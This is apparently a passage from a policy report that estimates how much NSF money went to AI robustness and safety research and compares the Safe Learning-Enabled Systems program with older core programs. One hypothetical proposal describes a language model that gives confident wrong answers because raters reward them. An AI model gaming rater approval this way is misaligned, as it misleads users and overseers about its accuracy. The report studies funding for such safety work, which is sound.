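The Verisig paper, by Ivanov and colleagues, acknowledges a contract with DARPA and the Air Force, a Navy grant, and NSF award CNS-1837244. It doesn't say which NSF program made the award, so it can't be counted as funded by the Cyber-Physical Systems program. It doesn't name DARPA's Assured Autonomy program either, but that program is the likely source of the DARPA money, because the University of Pennsylvania lists four of the paper's five authors among the faculty of its project on assuring systems with learned components.

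## Estimates of how much money went to this work

The most direct estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that studies science policy. Its researchers read a sample of award abstracts from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and estimated that about 6% of the AI money from NSF's CISE directorate went to robustness and safety. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%. The estimate covers CISE as a whole, so it can't be used to work out how much SaTC, CPS or FMitF spent on this work.

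### How the Federation made its estimate

When the Federation published its study in 2023, NSF had offered no breakdown of its AI funding by topic. The researchers therefore built one from the public award database:

1. They searched for CISE awards that matched any of nine terms, such as "machine learning," "computer vision" and "RL" (for reinforcement learning). This gave about 1,000 awards a year. They preferred to catch too many awards rather than too few, so many of the results had little to do with AI.
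2. They gave every award a random number and kept the 100 lowest in each year, for a total of 500.
3. They read each title and abstract and chose a main category. Four categories counted as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. The others were AI capabilities, applications of AI, and "other" for awards that were not about AI.
4. They dropped the "other" awards and calculated each category's share of the remaining money.

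Some awards received a second or third category. For example, an award for a new method that performs better on a benchmark and is easier to interpret would go under capabilities first and interpretability second.

| Category | Share of CISE's AI money | Change from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | about 6% | no trend |
| Interpretability | about 2% | no substantial growth |
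| Fairness | about 2% | no trend |
| Privacy | 5% or 6% by 2022 | strong growth |
| Any of the four as the main purpose | 10% to 15% | no trend |
| Any of the four as at least a partial purpose | about 18% | five-year figure only |

The Federation gave two versions of the growth in privacy research, and their final figures conflict. The share rises from 0.1% to about 5% in the summary, and from under 1% to over 6% in the body. The discrepancy doesn't affect the estimate for robustness, but it is a reason not to rely on differences of a percentage point.

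The 18% is best read as an upper estimate because it includes the full funding of any project that mentions robustness as a secondary goal, even if the team spends a tenth of its time on it.

The robustness category is close to safety-relevant work in the broad sense. It covers resistance to adversarial inputs, reliability in unfamiliar conditions, and research that identifies risks and ways systems fail. It would include both a defense against altered stop signs and a detector of unfamiliar X-rays. It could also include research on systems that pursue unintended goals, but the Federation did not count that research separately, so the study contains no estimate for safety-relevant work in the narrow sense.

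### How precise is the 6%?

The Federation warned that its figures were neither exact nor conclusive, but it gave no error range. A rough one is easy to calculate.

The first problem is the sample size. The researchers drew 500 awards and then removed those that were not about AI, so the shares rest on fewer than 500 awards, and the write-up doesn't give the number. If 60% were about AI, 300 would remain over five years, or 60 a year. If all grants were also the same size, 6% of the money would correspond to 18 of the 300 awards, or about 4 in a typical year.

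If *p* is the share in the sample and *n* is the number of AI awards, the Wilson formula, which works well for small counts, gives a 95% range of

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Assumption | Robustness awards | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One year, 60 AI awards | 4 of 60 | 3% to 16% |
| Five years, 40 AI awards a year | 12 of 200 | 3% to 10% |
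| Five years, 60 AI awards a year | 18 of 300 | 4% to 9% |
| Five years, 80 AI awards a year | 24 of 400 | 4% to 9% |

The assumption of 60 has little effect on the five-year figure. The one-year figures are too imprecise to be useful on their own.

But grants vary in size, which widens the range. If a year's sample has 60 awards of $500,000 each and four are for robustness, robustness gets 6.7% of the money. If one of those four is replaced by Penn State's part of the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, worth about $3 million, the share rises to 14%.

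The center had six awards, each with about a 10% chance of selection, so the chance that the sample included at least one of them was 47%.

As a rule of thumb, if the standard deviation of grant sizes equals their average, a sample is only as informative as half as many grants of equal size. The 300 awards would then count as 150, and the range for an estimate of 6% would be about 3% to 11%.

The Federation found no trend in robustness funding. However, even a large change would usually go undetected in a sample this small, so the new wording in SaTC's 2019 call may still have had an effect. If the true share had doubled from 4% in the first two years to 8% in the last two, a standard test would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. The apparent growth in privacy research is also uncertain. If it went from none of 60 awards in 2018 to four of 60 in 2022, a difference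 that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

These ranges don't account for sorting mistakes, which matter more for a small category than for a large one. If the researchers wrongly labeled 3% of the other 282 awards as robustness, they would have added eight or nine awards to a category that should have had about ten. Missing one in five genuine robustness awards would have a smaller effect, removing only about four.

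### Why the estimate doesn't settle the question for the core programs

The Federation did not sort the awards by program, so a SaTC project on adversarial examples and a project on the Reluplex verifier from CISE's Software and Hardware Foundations program would both count toward the 6%. The core programs could have supplied most of that money or only a small part of it.

The search also missed some work that the core programs funded. Its nine terms did not include "neural network" or "deep learning", so it would not have found an abstract that used only those words. Grants for safe control, such as the CPS Frontier project that helped pay for the barrier function papers, are especially easy to miss. The Federation also searched only CISE, which shares CPS with the Directorate for Engineering.

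### What the programs spent

SaTC has the best-documented budget of the three programs. NSF spent $129.8 million on it in fiscal year 2016 and $139.3 million in fiscal year 2021, the latest year with actual figures in NSF's 2023 budget request.

| Part of NSF | 2016, actual | 2021, actual | 2023, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISE | $70.9 million | $70.8 million | $75.8 million |
| Education directorate | $50.0 million | $60.0 million | $75.0 million |
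| Other directorates | $8.9 million | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Total | $129.8 million | $139.3 million | $159.3 million |

All of the growth between 2016 and 2021 came from education funding, which includes CyberCorps, a program that gives students scholarships in return for a period of service in cybersecurity jobs. Treating the full $139.3 million as research funding would overstate the research total by about three quarters.

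Excluding money from the education directorate, SaTC had $79.8 million in 2016 and $79.3 million in 2021, a cut after inflation. Attacks on models grew from a minor topic to a prominent one over those five years, so their share of the program must have left less money for other security research.

Even then, adversarial machine learning was one of many topics. In its plans for 2023, NSF gave it as an example of the sophisticated attacks that new systems should withstand. The same list included 5G networks, deepfakes, pandemic technology, hardware supply chains and quantum computing. The $10 million Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning comes to $2 million a year if spread over five years, a little under 3% of what CISE contributed to SaTC in 2021.

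The calls for proposals for FMitF and CPS give only planned funding. FMitF's last call listed $10.5 million a year. The first CPS competition, in 2009, had a planned budget of about $30 million, but that figure is too old to compare with the Federation's estimate.

Taking 6% of any of these budgets would be wrong because the Federation calculated that share from AI awards, whereas most of SaTC's money goes to subjects such as cryptography and network security. The share of SaTC that went to protecting models could be higher or lower than 6%, and the study contains no evidence either way.

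More recent totals may be harder to find. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) still includes SaTC among the agency-wide investments in its list of acronyms, but its table of contents no longer has a chapter on the program.

### Why 6% of $800 million is the wrong sum

The Federation of American Scientists put NSF's total AI funding at nearly $800 million a year. Multiplying this by 6% gives an estimate of $48 million a year for this work, but that estimate has little to support it.

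The main mistake is applying the 6%, which describes only CISE, to the $800 million, which covers every directorate. NSF's plan for fiscal year 2025 included $965.2 million for AI across the agency, more than CISE's entire budget of $932.7 million. NSF includes education, data and computing facilities in its AI investments, as well as research that applies AI to subjects such as agriculture and health. There is no reason to think 6% of that money also went to robustness.

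NSF's AI total is also unstable. The 2025 figure was 52% higher than the $635.7 million in NSF's plan for fiscal year 2024, although Congress gave the agency slightly less money overall. NSF may have moved a lot of money into AI, or it may have begun to count more of its existing work as AI. The same 6% would be $38 million using the 2024 total and $58 million using the 2025 total.

NSF notes that its AI funding may overlap with other topics and programs. A SaTC grant for research on adversarial examples could be in both the AI and SaTC totals, so adding them could count it twice.

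A better rough estimate starts from the number of awards. If 60% of the roughly 1,000 awards in each year's search were about AI, CISE made about 600 AI awards a year, and a 6% share for robustness and safety would be 36 awards. NSF's average research grant in fiscal year 2025 was $192,400 a year for three years, or $577,000 in all, so 36 awards of that size would commit about $21 million a year. The 4% to 9% range for that share gives $14 million to $31 million. If only 40% of the awards were about AI, the central estimate would fall to $14 million.

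This calculation applies a recent, agency-wide average to older CISE grants, so it shows only the order of magnitude. It suggests that NSF was spending about as much on robustness through ordinary competitions as the $20 million a year that the Federation attributed to NSF's programs dedicated to trustworthy AI. But the calculation covers all of CISE, and the Federation's shares don't show how much of the $21 million went through the core programs.

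### NSF and other federal funders

In *Spurring Science*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) counted grants from across the federal government. They used a commercial database of 235,692 competitive grants that started between January 2017 and May 2023. Software had already assigned each grant to a field of research, and they checked 200 grants by hand.

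Of the 19,459 federal AI grants identified, NSF made about 8,800, or 45%. The Navy was next with 2,300, followed by the National Institutes of Health with 2,000. AI was a larger share of the Navy's grants (28%) than of NSF's (13%), but NSF made far more grants overall.

The number of federal AI grants was also steady, at about 3,200 a year, so it is less likely that robustness research grew simply because the government was making more AI grants. The number of NSF AI grants could still have followed a different pattern.

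Schoeberl and Dohmen did not divide AI into topics, and they suggested that others do so. Their field also combines AI with image processing, so it differs from the Federation's sample. They counted only grants, not contracts. This omission matters most for learned controllers, because DARPA paid for much of that research through contracts. NSF's share of all federal money for safe learned control is probably smaller than its share of AI grants suggests.

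### How to count it properly

Someone could produce a much better estimate for the core programs without a large budget, because NSF publishes its award records through a free online service. The records include each award's funding program, dates, amounts and abstract, according to *NSF Awards*, a guide from the commercial data site AI Analytics.

The count should start with programs instead of keywords. AI Analytics points out that program labels don't reliably track research topics, since a computing, statistics, neuroscience or engineering program might fund a machine learning project. This makes it hard to find all of NSF's AI research by program, but not to find what SaTC funded, because the label identifies the program and a reader can identify the topic.

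Judging by their calls for proposals, the three programs together planned to make very roughly 140 awards a year, or 700 over five years. At five minutes per abstract, one person could read all 700 in about 60 hours, which would eliminate sampling error.

Disagreement remains about which projects qualify, so two people should sort the projects separately, using written rules, and publish how often they agreed. The overall rate of agreement is misleading when most projects don't qualify. Suppose each person marks 70 of the 700 projects as safety-relevant, but only 50 of those are the same. They agree on 660 projects, or 94%, mostly because so many projects obviously don't qualify. Of the 90 projects that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 50, or 56%.

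A standard measure called kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who each marked 10% of projects at random would agree on 82% of them. In the example, κ is (0.943 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The readers could then discuss the 40 disputed projects and report one total with them and another without.

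Each reader should also apply the broad and narrow definitions separately, because people on either side of the argument could dismiss a total based on a single "AI safety" label. Within the broad count, projects mainly about making models reliable should be separate from those that only include some work on it.

The money needs rules too:

- **Shared projects.** Awards with the same abstract should count as one project, with their amounts added together, minus any money that appears twice because a grant moved.
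- **Committed or planned amounts.** NSF's records include both the money it has committed to an award so far and the total it intends to give. The committed amount is better for finished projects but can be much too low for recent ones.
- **Awards with several sponsors.** If two programs share the cost of a grant, each should get credit only for its own part.

A language model could extend the count to all of CISE by sorting the 5,000 or so abstracts from the Federation's original search, while people check a sample of the results. This would show how much of the robustness money went through the core programs, which is the main thing missing from the Federation's study.

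### Joint funding

Even a perfect count of grants would not show what the research cost. Papers such as the one on the stop sign experiment had many funders, and their acknowledgements don't list how much each one gave. An award's full value is therefore too high an estimate of what NSF spent on one paper, and NSF's share leaves out what the other funders paid.

Joint funding also makes it hard to say who started a line of research. Intel was already paying for work on attacks against malware detectors when Georgia Tech received a federal grant to study them in 2017. Someone who read only NSF's records would think Georgia Tech's research on the subject began with that grant.

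### New labels for old work

When NSF adds a topic to a call, some scientists take up new research, while others describe their existing work in the call's terms. Both increase the number of abstracts about the topic, so counting abstracts can't show how much of the research is new.

The Federation recommended that NSF ask every applicant for AI funding to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and that reviewers favor projects that do. The policy might well improve the research, but it would also encourage all applicants to mention trustworthiness, so later counts could rise sharply for that reason alone.

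Security researchers may soon have more reason to use the AI label in their proposals. For fiscal year 2027, NSF proposed cutting CISE by 63% from its 2025 plan but AI by only 32%. Congress may not agree, since it gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026 after a request of $3.9 billion.

Abstracts can also omit relevant work, as happened with the grant behind Berkeley's spam filter attack. Someone doing the count could find such cases by also reading the papers listed under each award, but that would take far longer than 60 hours.

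### Students

Much of the money in a university grant pays for students. NSF estimated that its programs supported 40,200 graduate students in fiscal year 2025, or about 4% of all U.S. graduate students in science and engineering. Under its 2027 budget request, the number would fall to 13,000.

The students supported by these grants may matter more to safety research than the papers. A student who spends four years trying to break defenses against adversarial examples learns to distrust safeguards that have faced only weak attacks, and can later apply that habit to language models. The award fields that AI Analytics lists include the lead researcher but not the students, so totals based on those fields miss this benefit. To trace it, someone would have to collect the students' names from theses and acknowledgements, then find out where they went to work.

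### What would have happened anyway

The hardest thing to estimate is how much of the research would have happened without NSF. Some of it plainly would have, since neither the attack on defensive distillation nor Reluplex lists an NSF award. But these examples are weak evidence about smaller university projects without an industry sponsor.

Comparing teams that narrowly won a grant with teams that narrowly missed one could show how much this work depended on NSF's money. The money made little difference if the losing teams published nearly as much on the same subject, and a large difference if most of them moved to other subjects. NSF estimated that it funded 18% of research proposals in fiscal year 2025, so there should be plenty of near misses to study.

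Outsiders can't make this comparison from the public database, which, as AI Analytics notes, contains only funded proposals. NSF has the rejected proposals and the reviewers' ratings, but even it would have to be careful. Program officers consider more than ratings, so the funded and rejected proposals could differ in more than luck.

NSF has proposed a Metascience Unit to study how effective different ways of funding research are. The unit could run this comparison on SaTC proposals about attacks on models, starting with those from 2016 to 2018, when the topic was new and researchers had fewer other places to apply.

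## Comparison with NSF's first dedicated AI safety call

NSF issued the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) in February 2023 with $20 million for two years, part of it from the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The first 11 projects received $10.9 million. At $10 million a year, SLES was about as large as FMitF. If the Federation's 6% estimate is roughly right, SLES was perhaps half as large as CISE's existing spending on robustness.

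Seven of the 11 projects are about robots, vehicles, power grids and similar systems, so CPS could probably have funded them. Three others are about generative AI or learning in general, and would not have fit easily into any core program.

### How the call differed from the older ones

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) asked for robustness, verification and guarantees for whole systems, all of which the core programs already funded. Applicants had to define safety for the complete system in plain English, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. NSF returned proposals that were missing any required section.

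| Subject | SLES | Core programs |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Extreme events, unfamiliar conditions, human error | Attacks in SaTC, physical disturbances in CPS |
| Evidence of safety | Proof or rigorous testing | Formal methods required in FMitF |
| Guarantees for whole systems | Required in every proposal | A goal of CPS since its first call |
| Monitoring | Any learned system, including after deployment | Some CPS awards, for machines |
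| Inspecting a model's internal logic | A way to find behavior that testing misses | Interpretability in SaTC, for security and privacy |
| Attackers | Excluded | Central to SaTC |
| Physical system | Optional | Required in CPS |

SLES had less strict requirements for proof than FMitF. NSF wrote that verifying a learned component for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible," and expected many guarantees to be based on systematically generated test data from realistic but pessimistic conditions. The simulated taxiing tests of TaxiNet are close to what NSF described.

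NSF also wanted researchers to prepare for "unknown unknowns," dangers that nobody had listed in advance, by monitoring systems for hazards and odd behavior. Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that the question was how to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. Fisac and colleagues had already used CPS money to work on this problem with a drone that learned in flight while checking its assumptions. But under SLES, a team could also study it in a medical or financial model.

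The most significant addition for safety in the narrow sense is "competently achieving unintended objectives," which NSF lists among undesirable behaviors. A system that fails this way performs well at the wrong task. The core programs had no obvious place for most research on that problem.

SLES, NSF's first AI safety competition, excluded research on securing learned systems "against adversaries," so a proposal like the one for the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning would have been ineligible. NSF probably wanted to avoid duplicating SaTC, as it had when it excluded work on specific attacks from FMitF. Researchers could still apply techniques from adversarial research to other hazards, for example by training a robot against the worst weather it might encounter.

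NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tests. For example, one team might raise a pedestrian detector's accuracy from 95% to 97%, while another leaves it at 95% but trains the detector to flag when fog has made it unreliable. Both projects might prevent accidents, but only the second would qualify. Without such a rule, almost anyone in machine learning could have described their work as safety research. The rule did not exclude safety research that also makes models more capable.

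Two of the invented proposals that fit the core programs badly would have done better under SLES. The detector of unfamiliar X-rays is close to a typical SLES project. The study of a language model that writes confident wrong answers because raters reward them also fits, since the model is achieving an unintended objective. That team would still have needed a precise definition of safety, but it could have based the definition on a measurement, such as how often raters give high scores to false answers. The road sign project would have been out of scope because it was presented as a defense against attackers.

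### Who led the first projects

NSF announced the 11 projects by title and university, without naming the researchers. University announcements and workshop slides identify the lead investigators of four projects, and the leads of two more can reasonably be guessed. The next step is to look for earlier SaTC, CPS or FMitF awards to the same people on related subjects.

| Project | Lead investigator | Earlier core program award |
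|---|---|---|
| Offline design and online adaptation (Penn, Berkeley) | Nikolai Matni | CPS, 2020, as lead |
| Guaranteed tubes (Illinois, South Carolina) | Naira Hovakimyan | CPS, 2019, as team member |
| Safe reinforcement learning (Penn) | Rajeev Alur | Not established |
| Safety-aware learning (Wisconsin) | Sharon Li | Not established |
| Safety assessment (Nebraska, Augusta) | Probably Dung Hoang Tran | Not established |
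| Stress tests for autonomous vehicles (Virginia) | Possibly Madhur Behl | CPS early-career award |

At least two of the four confirmed leads had therefore already worked on a CPS grant, or three of six if the guesses are right.

The guess about Tran is probably right. University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Tran's verification tool to make autonomous vehicles safer and smarter* (2023) reported that he had won $529,041 from NSF to continue his work on a verification tool. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, from the partner institution, Augusta University, lists that university's share of the SLES project as $270,913. The two amounts total $799,954, which is $46 below the limit for the smaller class of SLES projects.

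It is less certain that Behl leads Virginia's SLES project. *Safe and Agile Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Behl, 2025) describes racing full-size driverless cars under his early-career award, work that is close to the project's subject. But another Virginia professor also attended the 2025 workshop for SLES investigators and guests, so Behl's attendance doesn't show that he leads the project.

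Two is also a minimum because the count relies mainly on the CPS community's website, where SaTC and FMitF awards are harder to find. Five projects have no identified lead. The true number of leads with earlier core program grants could be from two to 11, and someone with NSF's full award records could probably determine it quickly.

### Matni's robots

*Robust Learning for Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Daniilidis, 2022) presents work under a CPS award that began in September 2020. The abstract on CPS-VO compares a rover that defuses bombs with a racing drone. Both depend on cameras and need a neural network to interpret the images, but the rover should be cautious while the drone can take risks to go faster.

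The team planned to treat each network as a "noisy virtual sensor." The network would estimate something, such as the robot's position, and also learn how wrong the estimate might be. The controller could then leave a suitable margin, as a safety filter can for a known sensor error. The team would test this on quadcopters with cameras.

*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the new project by Matni and George Pappas. They will first train a robot for problems they can predict. Once in use, the robot should recognize situations outside its training, balance caution against learning more, and collect data for the next round of training. Matni's example is a four-legged robot that learns little from walking on flat ground but a lot from slipping on a patch of oil. He said he is "okay with losing a few robots" if the later ones succeed. The team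 wants a theory of how much each piece of data contributes to safety.

The CPS grant had more than eight months left when Penn published this account. Two of the same professors were still combining learning with control, trying to prove the result is safe, and planning to test it on robots. The loop from deployment back to training is new, but the CPS program could have funded that too.

Hovakimyan's case is similar. *Virtual Sully* (Sha, Hovakimyan and colleagues, 2022) is about an autopilot named after Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines. According to CPS-VO, the autopilot should identify a failure, work out what the damaged aircraft can still do, and plan a new flight. Hovakimyan's SLES project also involves handing control to a more dependable system. Taylor Tucker of the University of Illinois reported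 that the team is developing a version of the Simplex architecture that uses data to decide when a learned controller should hand over control, and hopes to test it on electric cars and quadrotors by the third year.

### Li's unfamiliar objects

The Wisconsin project is a better example of work that the core programs could not easily fund. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) shows a driving model that labels an unfamiliar object as a billboard with 95% confidence and treats the way ahead as safe. The slide with this example links to a video of a Tesla that nearly ran into a train.

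A model can make this mistake because of how a classifier calculates its confidence. Suppose it has only three labels and gives the object raw scores of 5 for billboard, 2 for car and 0 for pedestrian. The usual formula turns these into probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 1%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the formula leaves no probability for "none of these." If all three scores were ten points lower, the probabilities would be the same, even though such low scores might mean that the object resembles nothing in the training data. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can recover this information by using the raw scores, or signals deeper in the network, instead of the final percentages.

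The project would have been a poor fit for the core programs for the same reasons as the X-ray detector. It could have gone to CPS if Li and Zhu had limited it to vehicles, but they want general methods and are also interested in language models that take images as input.

But other parts of NSF were already funding closely related research. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023) reported that Li had won an early-career award from Robust Intelligence, a general AI program, for safe and adaptive learning in open-world environments. That was in July 2023, before NSF announced the SLES projects, so the Wisconsin project is new compared with the core programs but not with NSF as a whole.

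### A new name for an existing community?

One explanation of SLES is that NSF mostly gave researchers in control and formal methods another place to apply. The best evidence for this is a statement in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) that most SLES investigators, from both rounds, come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Alur is well placed to know because he leads an SLES project and organized the workshop. He and his colleagues also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing because they wanted other perspectives.

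The subjects of the first awards point the same way. Besides Matni's and Hovakimyan's projects, the seven about physical systems are a monitor for robots and cars at Princeton, control of power systems at Virginia Tech and Berkeley, Virginia's stress tests, the safety assessments at Nebraska and Augusta, and Alur's reinforcement learning project. Penn ASSET's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* explains that Alur's team will test its methods on a robot that cooks pasta and sets a table. (An eighth project, on reinforcement learning at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State, could go either way.)

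People from this community also helped bring about the call. Taylor Johnson lists FMitF among his funders in slides from VeriVITAL, his laboratory at Vanderbilt, and says that a workshop he co-led contributed to the creation of SLES. The workshop was to discuss safe and trustworthy AI "particularly through formal methods/verification and theory lenses," according to its agenda, CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022). Pavithra Prabhakar of NSF introduced the workshop's goals, and five months later she was one of the four program officers for SLES. Tran, who probably leads the Nebraska project, and his partner at Augusta, Weiming Xiang, are both former members of Johnson's laboratory. Their plan extends the "stars" that the laboratory's NNV tool uses to represent sets.

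Johnson's remark is one organizer's view of his own influence. The workshop was also broader than its agenda suggests, since one of its two keynotes was about auditing algorithms for bias and errors. If verification researchers had simply written NSF's call for themselves, one would expect it to insist on formal proof, but it did not.

### Or money for questions the core programs could not take?

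The other explanation fits the call's rules better. NSF excluded adversaries, which prevented SaTC researchers from submitting their usual work under a new name. It also made the physical system optional, which let in projects that CPS could not accept, including three of the 11 winners.

Li and Zhu's project is one of them. Harvard's project is about mathematical assurances that generative AI will behave as intended, in both the "near and long term," according to its title. UCLA and Illinois are developing algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences. One aim is alignment with human values. The Harvard and UCLA projects are the closest of the 11 to safety in the narrow sense, though NSF describes each in only a few sentences.

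The philanthropic money is weaker evidence that NSF needed outside help to fund a subject its existing programs neglected. NSF had already run a joint program with Intel on the security of cyber-physical systems, a subject well within its usual interests. David Corman was a contact for that program and later for SLES. The SLES funders could observe the reviews, but NSF made the award decisions.

The new wording also had limited effect on some topics. The call invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic, but none of NSF's 11 summaries mentions it. Although some projects may include such work anyway, the result resembles FMitF's early experience with machine learning.

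Both explanations are partly right. Most of the people seem to have come from fields that CPS and FMitF already supported, but the rules also allowed a smaller group of projects that did not fit those programs. The boundary with SaTC did not last long in practice. Alur and colleagues report that one of the four working groups at the 2025 workshop covered "Attacks and Defenses".

### Why 11 awards are too few

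Even a complete search of the leads' earlier grants would give only a rough estimate of how many researchers attracted by such a call had already held core program awards. If the search found that six of the 11 leads had held one, the 95% range for that share would be 28% to 79%, treating the 11 as a sample of those researchers.

Professors who run large robotics or verification groups often have several NSF grants, so many winners of any new computing program might have held a CPS award before. To interpret the overlap, NSF could compare the winners with the unsuccessful applicants. If both groups had held core program grants equally often, the applicants came from the existing research community. If the winners had held them much more often, the reviewers may have preferred familiar kinds of work, and newcomers with different questions may have applied and lost.

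The same researchers can also take up new questions, so a high overlap would not show that SLES funded more of the same kind of work. A better test would be to remove the names from each winner's earlier and later abstracts and ask readers whether the earlier program could have funded the later project. The second round of awards should roughly double the number of awards available for this test. That round may be the last, because NSF has archived the program, and its last deadline was in January 2024.
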